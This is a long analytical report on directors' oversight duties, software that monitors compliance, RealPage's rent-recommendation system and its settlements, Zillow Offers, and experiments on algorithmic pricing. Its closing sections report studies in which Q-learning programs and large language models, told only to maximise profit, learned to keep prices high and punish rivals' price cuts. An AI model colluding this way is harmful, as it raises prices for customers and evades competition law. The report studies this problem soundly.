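Legal commentators agree that few claims survive, but they don't give a rate. Claims survived at least in part in the Blue Bell, Boeing, McDonald's and Walmart cases between 2019 and 2023. In her second Boeing ruling, Zurn cites failed claims over Capital One, MetLife and Marriott, where shareholders had argued that updates about weak cybersecurity were red flags. Neither list is a fair sample, because a judge who is dismissing a case has reason to cite other dismissals, and law firms write most about surprising outcomes.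 A proper count would also have to include the suits that lawyers decided not to file after reading the board papers.

### The Meta trial

The first oversight claim to reach trial concerned Meta, Facebook's parent company, according to DLA Piper (2025). It arose from the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a British political consultancy obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. Shareholders wanted Mark Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers to repay the company about $8 billion in fines and legal costs. The largest item was a $5 billion fine from the Federal Trade Commission for breaking an earlier privacy order.

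The shareholders said that the directors had failed to oversee Zuckerberg and his chief operating officer, Sheryl Sandberg, as the two ran an illegal data-harvesting business. Insurance Journal reported that they also accused the board of overpaying the FTC to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. The defendants denied the allegations. According to PYMNTS, they argued that Cambridge Analytica had deceived Facebook, and that the company had robust systems for protecting data and had hired outside consultants to ensure it complied with the FTC's order.

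The trial opened on 16 July 2025 and was scheduled to last eight days. The parties settled on the second day, before Zuckerberg was due to testify. Under the terms reported in KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*, Meta received $190 million, all of it from the directors' and officers' liability insurance. The shareholders' lawyers planned to ask for up to 30% of that and $4.8 million in expenses, which would leave Meta about $128 million. The board also agreed to new policies on directors' conduct, insider trading and the protection of whistleblowers, and the company agreed to strengthen its privacy monitoring. Nobody admitted liability. The court had approved the settlement by 8 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026).

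The $190 million settlement was about 2.4% of the $8 billion. The claims may have been weak, or the insurance may not have covered more, and without a ruling there is no way to tell. Insurers covered the whole sum, so the directors paid nothing themselves. Companies usually buy this insurance for their directors, which means shareholders also fund some of the recovery through the premiums. Liability is supposed to supply the reason to act, one of the four conditions for control, and insurance weakens that reason. Directors still have some reason to act, because years of litigation and the prospect of cross-examination are unpleasant.

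In 2022 a judge ruled that two of Blue Bell's insurers did not have to cover the company, which left it to bear a $60 million shareholder settlement from 2020 on its own (Food Safety News, *Blue Bell's insurance carriers do not have to pay*, 2022). That settlement ended a related lawsuit but not *Marchand*, which went to trial in early 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage* (2026) notes that many other companies, by contrast, had insurers who paid to settle such claims. If that is the usual pattern, insurance explains why judges so rarely rule on these claims after hearing witnesses.

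The Blue Bell trial was the first to finish. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) described a win for the directors as highly probable, although testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court. The judge's calendar listed further oral argument for the week of 27 July 2026. A judgment on the trial evidence would give more guidance on how much oversight is enough than the Meta settlement can.

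### Boeing's second suit

In January 2024 a panel called a door plug flew off a Boeing 737-9 MAX at 15,000 feet. Workers at Boeing's factory had removed four bolts to repair rivets and not put them back. They made no record of the removal, and nobody inspected the work. Seven passengers and a crew member had minor injuries. American regulators then audited Boeing and alleged 97 breaches of their rules.

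Shareholders sued 25 current and former directors and officers, but by then Boeing's board had a lot of evidence in its favor. The board had discussed safety at every meeting. Its safety committee, which came out of the earlier settlement, had met at least 23 times in about two and a half years. Management had reported on inexperienced workers, defective parts from suppliers, debris left in aircraft and faulty records. The shareholders recited these reports over 95 pages of their complaint and called nearly all of them red flags.

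Zurn dismissed the suit in August 2026. She found that many of the reports concerned business risks, such as the difficulty of hiring, that others had no link to the accident, and that some did not tell the directors enough. For example, the board knew that regulators had sent Boeing letters of investigation and notices of formal action, but the shareholders did not show that the directors knew what these were about. Another report said that efforts to stop workers wrongly certifying steps as complete had not yet produced meaningful improvement, but Zurn found that this was not a red flag because the report also described what management was doing about it.

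Zurn's reasoning about the volume of reports is persuasive up to a point. If every report of a problem counted against the directors, they would have reason to ask for fewer reports, and she warned against turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". But the ruling also means that a vague report can protect a board better than a precise one. If a director reads that regulators have sent "notices" and does not ask what they contain, the director learns little and the shareholders have little to plead.

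Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advises boards to assign responsibility for mission-critical risks clearly and to record how they deal with the reports they receive. The advice is sensible, but a board could follow it mainly for the sake of the record, which is close to the "cosmetic compliance" that *Conceptualizing Caremark* says the duty exists to combat. A judge who reads the minutes at the start of a case will often find it hard to tell genuine oversight from compliance for the record.

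### When monitoring software misses a breach

Many companies now use AI to look for breaches of law, by screening payments or sorting internal complaints. Matera argues that this changes what counts as evidence of good faith but not the legal standard. He expects judges to look for evidence that directors knew where the software was used, made a manager responsible for it, received regular reports on its performance and had a way to hear about anomalies. Directors would not have to understand the model itself.

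As of May 2026, no Delaware court had decided an oversight claim about AI, according to *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026).

The law requires a payments company to report suspicious transfers. The company uses a program to screen every transfer and pass the doubtful ones to compliance staff, so it has delegated the decision to let a transfer through. After an update in January, the program stops detecting one common suspicious pattern, and over nine months a criminal group moves $30 million through the company. The board's quarterly reports show nothing unusual. A regulator then fines the company $20 million.

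The company pays the fine, and its shareholders bear the cost. The directors are almost certainly not liable, because they had a reporting system and received no warning. Matera accepts this result, since a board "cannot consciously disregard a signal that never appears". The head of compliance has a duty of oversight for her own area, but if she did not know about the fault, she did not act in bad faith either. Nobody at the company would then be personally liable under the duty of oversight.

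One reply is that directors can also avoid liability when people do the screening, as AmSouth's directors did in *Stone*. If that outcome is acceptable, it is hard to see why a board should be liable for a program's error but not for a clerk's honest mistake.

Matera replies that a malfunction of the monitor can itself be a red flag. Suppose the quarterly reports had shown alerts falling by 60% after the January update while transfers grew, and a partner bank had twice written to the directors about customers the program had cleared. A board that saw this and did nothing would be in a much weaker position. Matera gives similar examples, including alert rates that stay stable for no apparent reason and software whose results differ from what whistleblowers or regulators find.

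This is consistent with the case law, but the second Boeing ruling suggests that it would seldom lead to liability. A fall in alerts looks like good news, and a judge might well treat it as what Zurn called a "yellow flag". The shareholders would have to find the figures in the board papers, since they would not normally have the program's logs at that stage. The richer records that Matera expects AI to produce are therefore most useful to shareholders whose claims have already survived that stage. If management had told the board that it was looking into the drop, the directors could probably rely on that.

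A board might also have installed the program and never asked anyone to test it or report on it. The claim would then be that the directors had no oversight system for a central legal risk, as in *Marchand*. Akin thinks it plausible that even well-governed companies have adopted AI so fast that their boards lack the minimum reporting the duty requires. But directors meet that low minimum if they try to run a reasonable board-level system, and a short quarterly report on the program might be enough.

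Such a report would need to cover the suspicious transfers the program missed, which the program cannot identify itself. Someone has to check a sample of the transfers it cleared, or send through fake suspicious ones and count how many it catches. Boeing similarly tested its human inspectors by leaving objects in aircraft on purpose to see whether they found them. Management reported this measure, among others, to the board's safety committee.

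People sometimes hold back bad news deliberately, and their intentions can matter for liability. Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026) reports an executive's trial testimony that the company found possible listeria contamination in 2011 and that the chief executive of the time stopped further testing and sold the products. Bloomberg Law's *Former Blue Bell CEO Defends Safety Practices* (2026) reports the former chief executive's testimony that the company's leaders regularly reviewed inspection reports. A court that believed the first account could find that an officer had acted in bad faith. A program that fails to pass on a warning has no intentions for a court to examine, so replacing a person who might have hidden a problem with software removes a possible defendant as well as a source of concealment.

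### A stricter duty

The most direct way to close the gap would be to hold directors liable for negligence in overseeing software that the company relies on to comply with the law. In the payments case, shareholders could then ask whether a careful board would have had the January update tested. Britain's Senior Managers regime already works somewhat like this, since the regulator does not have to prove bad faith.

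Delaware's judges have long resisted a stricter duty of care because a decision that turned out badly tends to look careless in hindsight. Matera also opposes it, arguing that liability for failing to detect a risk would turn the duty into an ordinary negligence rule. A stricter duty would also achieve little unless the legislature limited exculpation clauses. In March 2025 the legislature instead passed SB 21, which gave boards more protection in deals involving conflicts of interest.

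Judges could make the duty stricter without new legislation by reading "good faith" more broadly, and a dispute over how broadly to read it is now before the Delaware Supreme Court. In October 2026 the Court of Chancery blocked the internet company Cloudflare's plan to restructure its shares so that its founders would keep voting control. SB 21 protects such a plan if a committee of independent directors approves it in good faith. The judge, Travis Laster, found the directors independent and not negligent. But he found a reasonable chance that shareholders could prove the committee had acted to appease the founders, according to Law360's *Del. Blocks Cloudflare Founder Control Recapitalization*.

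Sonnenfeld and Tian (2026), in *Cloudflare's appeal won't fix what's broken in Delaware's Chancery Court*, object that bad faith in Delaware has always required knowing wrongdoing. They say Laster relied on thin evidence, such as the board's use of the messaging app Signal and the chief executive's temper. Their account is hostile, and a committee that follows procedure only to please a founder does seem to lack good faith in the everyday sense. Headlines collected by the CLS Blue Sky Blog show that the Supreme Court had accepted the appeal by 12 November 2026 and was still considering it on 22 November.

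The Supreme Court's ruling in Cloudflare could affect oversight claims because they also use the term "good faith", although Cloudflare is not an oversight case and concerns an order blocking a transaction, not damages against directors. If the court agrees that directors can show every outward sign of care and still lack good faith, shareholders could argue that a board's well-documented review of its software was a formality. If it requires knowing wrongdoing, the payments company's directors will be as protected from liability as before.

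### A duty that was already weak

A sceptic could say that none of this has much to do with algorithms. In 1996 Allen described the claim as nearly unwinnable, and the directors in *Stone* escaped liability for a failure by human staff. The two Boeing suits support the sceptic particularly well. One followed the 737 MAX crashes, in which flight-control software played a part, and the other followed an accident in which a door plug came off because bolts were missing. The same judge heard both cases, and the result depended on what the directors had asked and heard about safety, not on whether software or a mechanic had made the mistake.

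Shareholders of Regions Bank sued over overdraft fees on purchases that customers had enough money to cover when the bank authorised them. Banks typically charge such fees automatically. In September 2025 the Delaware Court of Chancery let claims proceed against some of the directors, partly because a federal regulator had found that Regions could have stopped the illegal practice in 2019 and intentionally delayed. Automation did not protect those directors from the claims, because people allegedly knew about the practice and could have ended it.

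The objection is right about the cases decided so far, and neither Meta nor Boeing is evidence that AI has defeated the duty of oversight. It is less convincing about companies that use software to do the monitoring. The duty covers what directors know or deliberately avoid knowing, so a program that decides which problems they see also affects what they can later be liable for ignoring. Whether that leaves companies under less control depends largely on whether the software misses more breaches than the staff it replaces. Companies can measure that difference, which no court ruling can settle.

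## Human approval of software-recommended prices

Boards are far removed from individual pricing decisions, so many companies rely on an employee to approve the prices that software recommends. A recommended price takes effect only when a person accepts it. This requirement is supposed to keep the software from setting prices itself.

An employee who approves a software-recommended price is deciding it if they form their own view and can change or reject the price about as easily as approve it. If they normally just let recommendations through, they are only confirming them. The two look the same from outside because both end in a click, like the one the Citigroup trader used to dismiss hundreds of warnings. A useful test is whether prices would change if the company removed the employee. If they wouldn't, the company had already delegated the decision to the software.

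The best-documented case concerns RealPage, a Texas company and the largest American supplier of software for setting apartment rents. The Justice Department and a group of states sued it in August 2024 and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that the landlords had unlawfully shared confidential data through RealPage and used its software to align their rents. Whether sharing software can amount to an unlawful agreement is separate from how much the landlords' staff influenced the rents they approved.

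### How the software arrived at a rent

The amended complaint, printed in the Federal Register (2025), describes how rents were set using two similar programs, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM). These are the government's allegations, and the case against RealPage ended before they could be tested at trial.

1. Landlords gave RealPage access to their leasing records, which it pooled. These showed the rents tenants actually paid after discounts, who had renewed, when leases would end and how many people had applied. The two programs priced about 3 million apartments, but RealPage also collected records through its other products, which brought the total to more than 16 million.
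2. Each night the software compared actual lettings for every floor plan in a building with its forecast, and recommended a different rent if the two diverged. It could also recommend an increase when supply and demand were in balance, because competitors' rents had gone up.
3. To choose the size of the change, it used competitors' leases to estimate how many tenants the building would gain or lose at each rent. It never went below a minimum calculated from comparable buildings, but it could exceed the corresponding maximum.
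4. The building's manager reviewed the recommendations by 9:30 each morning and could accept them, keep the previous day's rents or enter different ones.
5. A pricing adviser reviewed every refusal. The adviser worked for RealPage or, at some landlords, was an employee whom RealPage had certified. If the adviser disagreed with the refusal, the dispute went to the regional manager, who was usually the boss of the person who had refused.

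Refusing RealPage's recommended rents took more work than accepting them. A manager could accept many recommendations at once but had to refuse them one by one, and each refusal needed "specific business commentary", even if the manager only wanted to keep the rent unchanged. RealPage wanted the manager to cite a fact that the model could not take into account, such as renovation work in the building, and did not accept a preference for another price as a reason.

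Landlords could also skip the morning review by turning on auto-accept for changes within set limits. The default limits were 3% a day and 8% a week, so a $2,000 rent could reach $2,160 within a week without anyone approving a change. With *partial* auto-accept, the software accepted a larger change up to the limit, so a recommended rise of 5% under a 4% limit became a rise of 4%.

Landlords could change the limits on auto-accept or switch it off. But RealPage instructed staff in internal guidance to confirm that it was on for new clients, and its training material described building enough trust that clients would eventually "accept all recommendations". If a landlord objected, advisers were to suggest turning auto-accept on with limits of 0%, so that it accepted nothing. After that, they would only have to persuade the landlord to widen the limits.

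### How often managers refused

RealPage says landlords were free to reject its recommended rents and often did. Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, quote its statement that a recommendation "may be followed, modified, or ignored by an apartment provider". They also cite a press report that managers accepted 80 to 90% of recommended rents. According to the complaint, however, landlords accepted only between 40 and 50% of recommendations for new leases from January 2017 to June 2023. That figure uses RealPage's definition, which counts a recommendation as accepted if the final rent for the floor plan is within 1% of it.

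The government replies that the 1% band is too narrow to measure influence. Nearly 60% of final rents were within 2.5% of the recommendation and more than 85% were within 5%, so if the software recommended $2,000, the landlord usually charged between $1,900 and $2,100.

Neither side's percentages measure how much the software influenced rents. If most recommended daily changes were small, as the default limit of 3% suggests, a manager who ignored the software and kept yesterday's rent would still usually have been within 5% of the recommendation, and sometimes within 1%. Measuring the software's influence would require comparing the actual rents with those the same managers would have set without it.

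According to the complaint, the software still affected rents after a manager rejected its recommendation. Once the manager had set the rent for a floor plan, the software used it to calculate a price for each apartment and lease length. For landlords who used a setting that RealPage strongly recommended, this calculation took account of when competitors' leases would expire. With that setting on, a manager who overrode every recommendation would still have charged rents that partly reflected competitors' confidential data.

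Managers also had little reason to refuse an increase. Landlords who bought RealPage's advisory service agreed to judge the software by revenue growth instead of occupancy, and to make sure that leasing agents' commissions encouraged the same goal. A local manager might know that a rent was too high for the neighbourhood, but objecting meant writing a justification, arguing with an adviser and perhaps explaining the decision to a superior, in order to protect occupancy when the software was judged on revenue.

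Experiments suggest that people are more willing to follow software when they can change its answers, even slightly. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked people to make forecasts with the help of an imperfect statistical model. Participants were much more likely to rely on the model if they could adjust its forecasts, and the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. A landlord's staff who trim a recommended rent increase from 5% to 3% may similarly feel in charge, although the recommendation has determined most of the result.

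Human overrides can make decisions worse. In a field experiment at a car-parts retailer, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) found that merchants who overrode a program's stocking decisions reduced profits by about 6% on average. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone. These findings give firms a reason to discourage overrides. RealPage's advisers similarly defended their role as a check on managers who might act on emotion.

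The experiments measure success by accuracy or by the firm's profit. A manager who lowers a rent out of sympathy, or because they overestimate the risk of vacancy, makes a mistake by the landlord's standards but saves the tenant money. When software removes such mistakes across thousands of buildings, landlords gain and tenants may lose. Tenants had no say in how the landlord judged its staff, so staff approval was never likely to protect them.

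### Estimates of the effect on rents

Pricing software can raise rents without coordination between landlords. If a manager is slow to notice changes in demand, software that responds faster should raise rents sooner when demand grows and cut them sooner in a slump. Calder-Wang and Kim found both effects by combining annual data on American apartment buildings from 2005 to 2019 with a hand-collected record of when management companies adopted the software. Adopters charged lower rents and filled more apartments than non-adopters did in comparable buildings between 2008 and 2010, but charged more and filled fewer during the recovery of 2014 to 2016.

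Calder-Wang and Kim looked for coordination by comparing a model in which each landlord maximises its own profit with one in which all users of the same software set rents as if to maximise their combined profit. They estimated how renters in ten cities chose between buildings, then inferred landlords' costs under each model. If a model is right, the costs it implies should be unrelated to outside factors that affect only mark-ups.

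The test favoured the explanation that YieldStar users set prices to maximise their combined profit, and that users of a rival program, LRO, separately did the same. It found no significant evidence of coordination between the two groups. RealPage bought LRO in December 2017, and the result for the period after that was not statistically significant. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that the extra mark-up averaged $25 a month per apartment in 2019, across 4.2 million apartments. They give the annual total as about $1.5 billion, although $25 a month for that many apartments comes to $1.26 billion a year.

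*The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024), by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, gives a higher figure. It estimates that in 2023 coordination cost tenants in buildings that used the software $70 a month, or 4% of their rent, for a total of $3.8 billion.

The method relies on the *elasticity of demand*, the percentage of tenants a landlord loses for each 1% increase in rent. The Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) took two values from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's paper. The elasticity is 4.79 for a typical building that raises its rent alone, because tenants can move next door, but only 1.93 if every building raises its rent together. The economists placed each group of software users between these values according to its share of the local market.

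In the textbook formula, a landlord's most profitable margin, as a share of the rent, is 1 divided by the elasticity of demand. For a building acting alone, that margin is about 21%. If a quarter of a city's apartments acted together, the elasticity would fall to about 4.1 and the margin would rise to about 25%. With costs unchanged, rents in those buildings would be nearly 5% higher.

The council calls its figure a likely lower bound because it leaves out landlords who do not use the software but can charge more when their competitors do. The figure is a lower bound only if the software's users were coordinating, which the council assumed based on Calder-Wang and Kim's test. If they were not, the cost of coordination was zero. Because the council relied on that test, the two estimates do not confirm each other. The council also had only average figures for whole metropolitan areas. Axios'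 *Pricing software adds billions to rental costs, White House says* (2024) reported RealPage's complaint that the council had never contacted it.

Calder-Wang and Kim are more cautious. They had no access to the algorithm, so they cannot explain how coordination would arise, and they take no position on whether it was legal. They also presented slides in February 2026 that give the extra mark-up as $53 a month, more than double the figure in their paper of the same month. They describe the results there as "not forensic evidence of collusion or price fixing".

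Other economists have tried to explain why the effect is only $25. According to an article on PYMNTS, when most apartments are full, a landlord's competitors have little room for tenants who leave over a rent increase. Competition then does little to restrain rents even without coordination, so landlords gain less by coordinating. *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary paper by Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), examines whether rents rose because landlords coordinated or only because they learned more about demand from pooled data. In economic theory, pooled data can raise rents even if every landlord acts independently.

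The evidence therefore supports some effect on rents but does not establish its cause. An individual tenant would find it hard to notice even a $25 difference in monthly rent, let alone attribute it to software.

### What the settlements changed

RealPage settled with the Justice Department in November 2025, and a federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). The approved settlement is a consent judgment, which is enforceable as a court order. RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing, according to Rico (2025) of the Associated Press.

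Under the terms described in the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), RealPage's software may no longer use competing landlords' non-public data to calculate rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage may still train its models on such data if they are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Its existing models may not distinguish between areas smaller than a state, and new ones may not distinguish between areas within the country. RealPage must also stop surveying landlords by telephone or e-mail for their competitors' use.

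Under the terms, RealPage may not obstruct a landlord who wants to reject a recommendation, and it may not require or reward acceptance. Each landlord must set its own limits for auto-accept. If the software can go above the maximum calculated from comparable rents, it must be able to go below the minimum by the same percentage, which the landlord chooses.

A monitor will check RealPage's compliance with the judgment for three years, and the government can extend the monitoring by up to 18 months. RealPage's general counsel must certify compliance every year, and officials may inspect the software's code. The judgment lasts seven years, but the government can end it after four.

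These terms make it easier for a manager to refuse a recommended rent, but they do not require anyone to review a rent before it takes effect. A landlord can still set wide limits, turn on auto-accept and delegate the decision as before. The restrictions on data are likely to matter more because, like the hard limits in automated trading, they work whether or not a manager is paying attention. Someone still has to check that RealPage has applied the restrictions.

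Critics doubt that the restrictions are tight enough. The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit group that favours strong enforcement, pointed out that landlords may still enter data they have themselves gathered about competitors, and that RealPage may use it to calculate their rents. In a city with a few large landlords, this data could cover much of the market. The institute also found the definition of a competing property ambiguous. On one reading, RealPage could keep using current data from all its pricing clients, and the settlement would have almost no effect.

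Its other objection would hold even if RealPage used no confidential data. If the software recommended a 20% increase to every landlord in a city, each could reject that as excessive and raise rents by 10%, fairly confident that competitors had received similar advice. The records would show that managers rejected every recommendation, yet rents would still be well above the competitive level. The example is extreme, but it shows why a high rejection rate is weak evidence that people are in control.

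*Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns* (Perlman, 2026) reports that the government answered eight public comments before the judge approved the settlement, and maintained that the settlement fully resolved the problem. The law firm Taft came close to agreeing with the critics when it told landlords, in *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, that they could carry on "mostly with business as usual". The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025) noted that RealPage had already made the changes it was committing to. This may mean that the settlement required little, or that the lawsuit had changed RealPage's conduct before it ended.

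Which side is right depends on rents in the affected cities after RealPage's models have run on older data for some time. The institute asked the Justice Department to keep watching those rents and reopen the matter if they stayed too high. Tracking rents would be a better test than counting how often managers click "accept".

The landlords settled separately. Greystar, the largest American apartment manager, agreed not to use software that draws on competitors' non-public data or gives Greystar a financial incentive to accept recommendations. The *Final Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of North Carolina contains no admission. Greystar also agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reported. That is less than $9 for each of the roughly 820,000 apartments it manages. LivCor, another landlord, settled with nine states for the same amount, according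 to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

Willow Bridge, which manages over 240,000 apartments, reached a proposed settlement in July 2026. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026), the company may use its own pricing program if the program does not pool data from different owners. The company will have a monitor only if it breaks the terms or uses an outside supplier's program without an adequate certificate that the program complies.

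Tenants brought their own class action against RealPage and many landlords. The settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, lists a fund of $359,925,000 for people who rented apartments priced with the software between October 2018 and November 2025. The settling defendants deny wrongdoing. A federal court has since approved the deal (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*).

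### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, used software to set prices in a business where it lost money itself when the prices were wrong. In 2018 it began buying homes from their owners through its Zillow Offers service. It estimated what each home would sell for a few months later, made an offer based on that estimate, carried out repairs and put the home back on the market.

In the third quarter of 2021 Zillow bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. That November it wrote down the value of its unsold homes by $304 million, because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It forecast up to $265 million in further losses for the fourth quarter and announced that it would close its home-buying business and cut about 25% of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said that house prices had proved much harder to predict than the company had expected. The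 home-buying business lost about $881 million that year.

Shareholders sued Zillow and its executives in federal court in Seattle for misleading investors about the business. They alleged that, to buy more homes, Zillow had added money to the values its algorithm produced and kept its pricing analysts from correcting offers they thought were too high. Zillow denied wrongdoing, and in December 2022 the judge allowed part of the case to proceed.

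If the allegation is true, the algorithm was only part of the problem, because managers also took away the analysts' power to correct prices and then raised the offers themselves to pursue growth. The analysts had knowledge and a reason to object. A building manager using RealPage's system was in nearly the opposite position, able to reject a recommended rent but gaining nothing by doing so.

Neither company's staff stopped the prices in time, but Zillow stopped because it lost money. When it paid too much for a home, it had to sell at a loss, which appeared in its accounts within months. A landlord that charges too much receives the extra rent as income. The usual risk is an empty apartment, but that risk shrinks if neighbouring landlords also raise their rents. The gap between the elasticities of 4.79 and 1.93 measures this effect. The landlord's accounts would then show no sign of a problem.

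The comparison is limited because Zillow's software made wrong forecasts, whereas RealPage's may have done what its clients wanted, in which case the landlords had no error of their own to correct. Tenants bore the cost, and only a lawsuit could shift it back to the companies.

If Calder-Wang and Kim's estimate is about right, the class settlement returns a small part of the extra rent to tenants. The fund comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments before lawyers' fees. That is less than four months of the extra $25 a month, and the settlement covers just over seven years. The defendants also had legal costs, and the tenants might have won nothing at trial. Zillow, by contrast, absorbed its pricing losses in full.

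## High prices without an agreement

The landlords that used RealPage's software all supplied data to the same company, so tenants and the government could accuse them of acting together. If each landlord had bought its own program, and the programs had used only advertised rents, that accusation would have been much harder to make, though rents might still have risen. Economists have tested whether separate pricing programs can keep prices high without human help. American courts have begun to decide what the law requires of firms that use the same program.

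### What the law forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. In the EU, Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which rivals knowingly cooperate without a formal deal. Neither law makes a high price illegal in itself. EU law separately forbids dominant firms from charging unfair prices, but regulators rarely bring such cases.

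Suppose two hardware chains sell the same drill for $110, and both raise the price to $125. If their pricing managers agreed on the increase by telephone, that is *express collusion*. Software can carry out such an agreement. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty in the United States to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to apply them.

In a *hub-and-spoke* arrangement, each chain's manager promises a software supplier to charge the prices that the supplier's program recommends, on the understanding that the other chain will do the same. The managers never speak to each other. The supplier is the hub, the chains are the spokes, and lawyers call the understanding between the chains the rim.

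The two chains may also keep prices high without any understanding between them. Each chain's program checks the other's website every few minutes and matches any price cut, so a cut wins few customers and neither program makes one. This is *parallel pricing*. Economists call it tacit collusion if the firms keep prices above the competitive level because each can expect the other to punish a cut.

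Customers pay $125 in every case, but parallel pricing without an agreement is lawful. American courts treat price-fixing between competitors as illegal *per se*, so a plaintiff who proves the agreement need not prove that it did harm. The same rule applies to the rim of a hub-and-spoke arrangement, which is the agreement among the competitors. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*, examining whether they actually harmed competition.

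The EU's concept is somewhat broader. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system capped online discounts at 3% and announced the cap to travel agencies through the system's internal mail. The EU Court of Justice ruled that national courts could presume that an agency had taken part in the plan, but only if it knew of the message and had not distanced itself.

The law requires an agreement partly because courts have no good remedy without one. A judge can order rivals to stop talking to each other, but cannot sensibly order a petrol station to ignore the price across the road. Ordering it to charge a competitive price would turn the court into a price regulator. Another reason, according to *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), is that competition authorities have thought tacit collusion extremely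 difficult for people to achieve. The paper's experiment suggests that it may be easier for software.

### Two programs in a simulated market

Calvano and colleagues let two pricing programs compete in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of trial and error. Each program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from every price it could charge in every situation it could face. In this case it had 15 possible prices, and the situation was the pair of prices from the previous round, so the table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each round the program revised the entry it had just used:

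new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next round)

The learning rate α, the weight given to the latest round, was 0.15 in the main experiment. The discount factor δ, the weight given to future profit, was 0.95. The programs began by choosing prices at random, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. They had no information about demand, no way to communicate and no instruction to cooperate.

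The paper measures the outcome with an index of profit gain:

Δ = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

An index of 0 means the programs earned no more than competitors would, and an index of 1 means they earned as much as a perfect cartel. Production cost $1 a unit. From the paper's demand formula one can calculate that the competitive price was about $1.47, which gave each firm a profit of 0.223 per round, and that the monopoly price was about $1.92, which gave each firm 0.337. The index averaged 0.85 in the main experiment, so each program must have earned about 0.320:

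(0.320 − 0.223) / (0.337 − 0.223) = 0.097 / 0.114 ≈ 0.85

The average stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied the learning rate and the amount of random experimentation. When both programs settled on the same price, that price was most often $1.78, about a fifth above the competitive price.

High prices alone would not prove collusion, because badly trained programs might miss a chance to profit from a lower price. To test this, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. If both programs were charging $1.78, a cut to $1.58 would raise that round's profit by about 10%, according to the same demand formula. But in the next round, the other program cut its own price by about 13%, to roughly $1.54. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds, and the program that had cut first ended up 3 to 4% worse off overall. Across all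 the sessions, this punishment made the first cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

In some runs, the researchers removed the programs' memory so that the programs could not punish price cuts. In others, they gave future profit little weight. In both cases, prices fell close to the competitive level. This is the paper's best evidence that the programs had learned a strategy, because they kept prices high mainly when punishing price cuts could work.

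The effect weakened in more complicated markets. The index fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four. When one firm entered and left at random, the index dropped below 60% and punishments became so mild that many price cuts were profitable.

### Slow learning and unfamiliar rivals

With learning and experimentation rates in the middle of the range, the programs needed about 850,000 rounds on average to settle. That would take about eight years for a shop that changed its prices every five minutes. Prices began to rise well before the programs settled, but few firms would tolerate years of partly random pricing.

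A firm could train its program in a simulation before using it, but the program would then meet a rival it had not trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new rivals, the index fell from 85% to about 20%. It recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original learning time, but that is still tens of thousands of rounds, and real markets change in the meantime.

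The results also depend on how engineers design the program. Calvano and colleagues discuss a 2008 study by Waltman and Kaymak in which programs without memory restricted output even more than programs that could punish each other, a result that looks more like bad learning than collusion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence Design on Pricing*, Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) found that similar programs priced much more competitively if they also estimated, after each round, what other prices would have earned. An engineer might choose between these designs for speed or cost without knowing that the choice affects what customers pay.

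### Language models as pricing agents

A firm can use a large language model to set prices without first training it in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) tested such models in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues used. Each model received every firm's past prices and the demand for its own product, along with instructions in everyday language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention collusion or retaliation, or that the competitor was also a computer.

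Prices quickly rose above the competitive level under two versions of the instructions, but small differences in wording had a large effect. One version mentioned that a lower price could sell more units. The other repeated that the model should focus on long-run profit, which is a sentence an employee would have no reason to show to a lawyer. That version brought the two firms close to the profit of a single monopolist.

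The models wrote down their reasoning before setting each price, and those with the more profitable instructions wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether this reasoning affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier point and replaced a model's notes with notes warning against a price war, taken from another session. The model then set substantially higher prices. The models' reactions to each other's prices also fitted a pattern of punishment that faded over several rounds.

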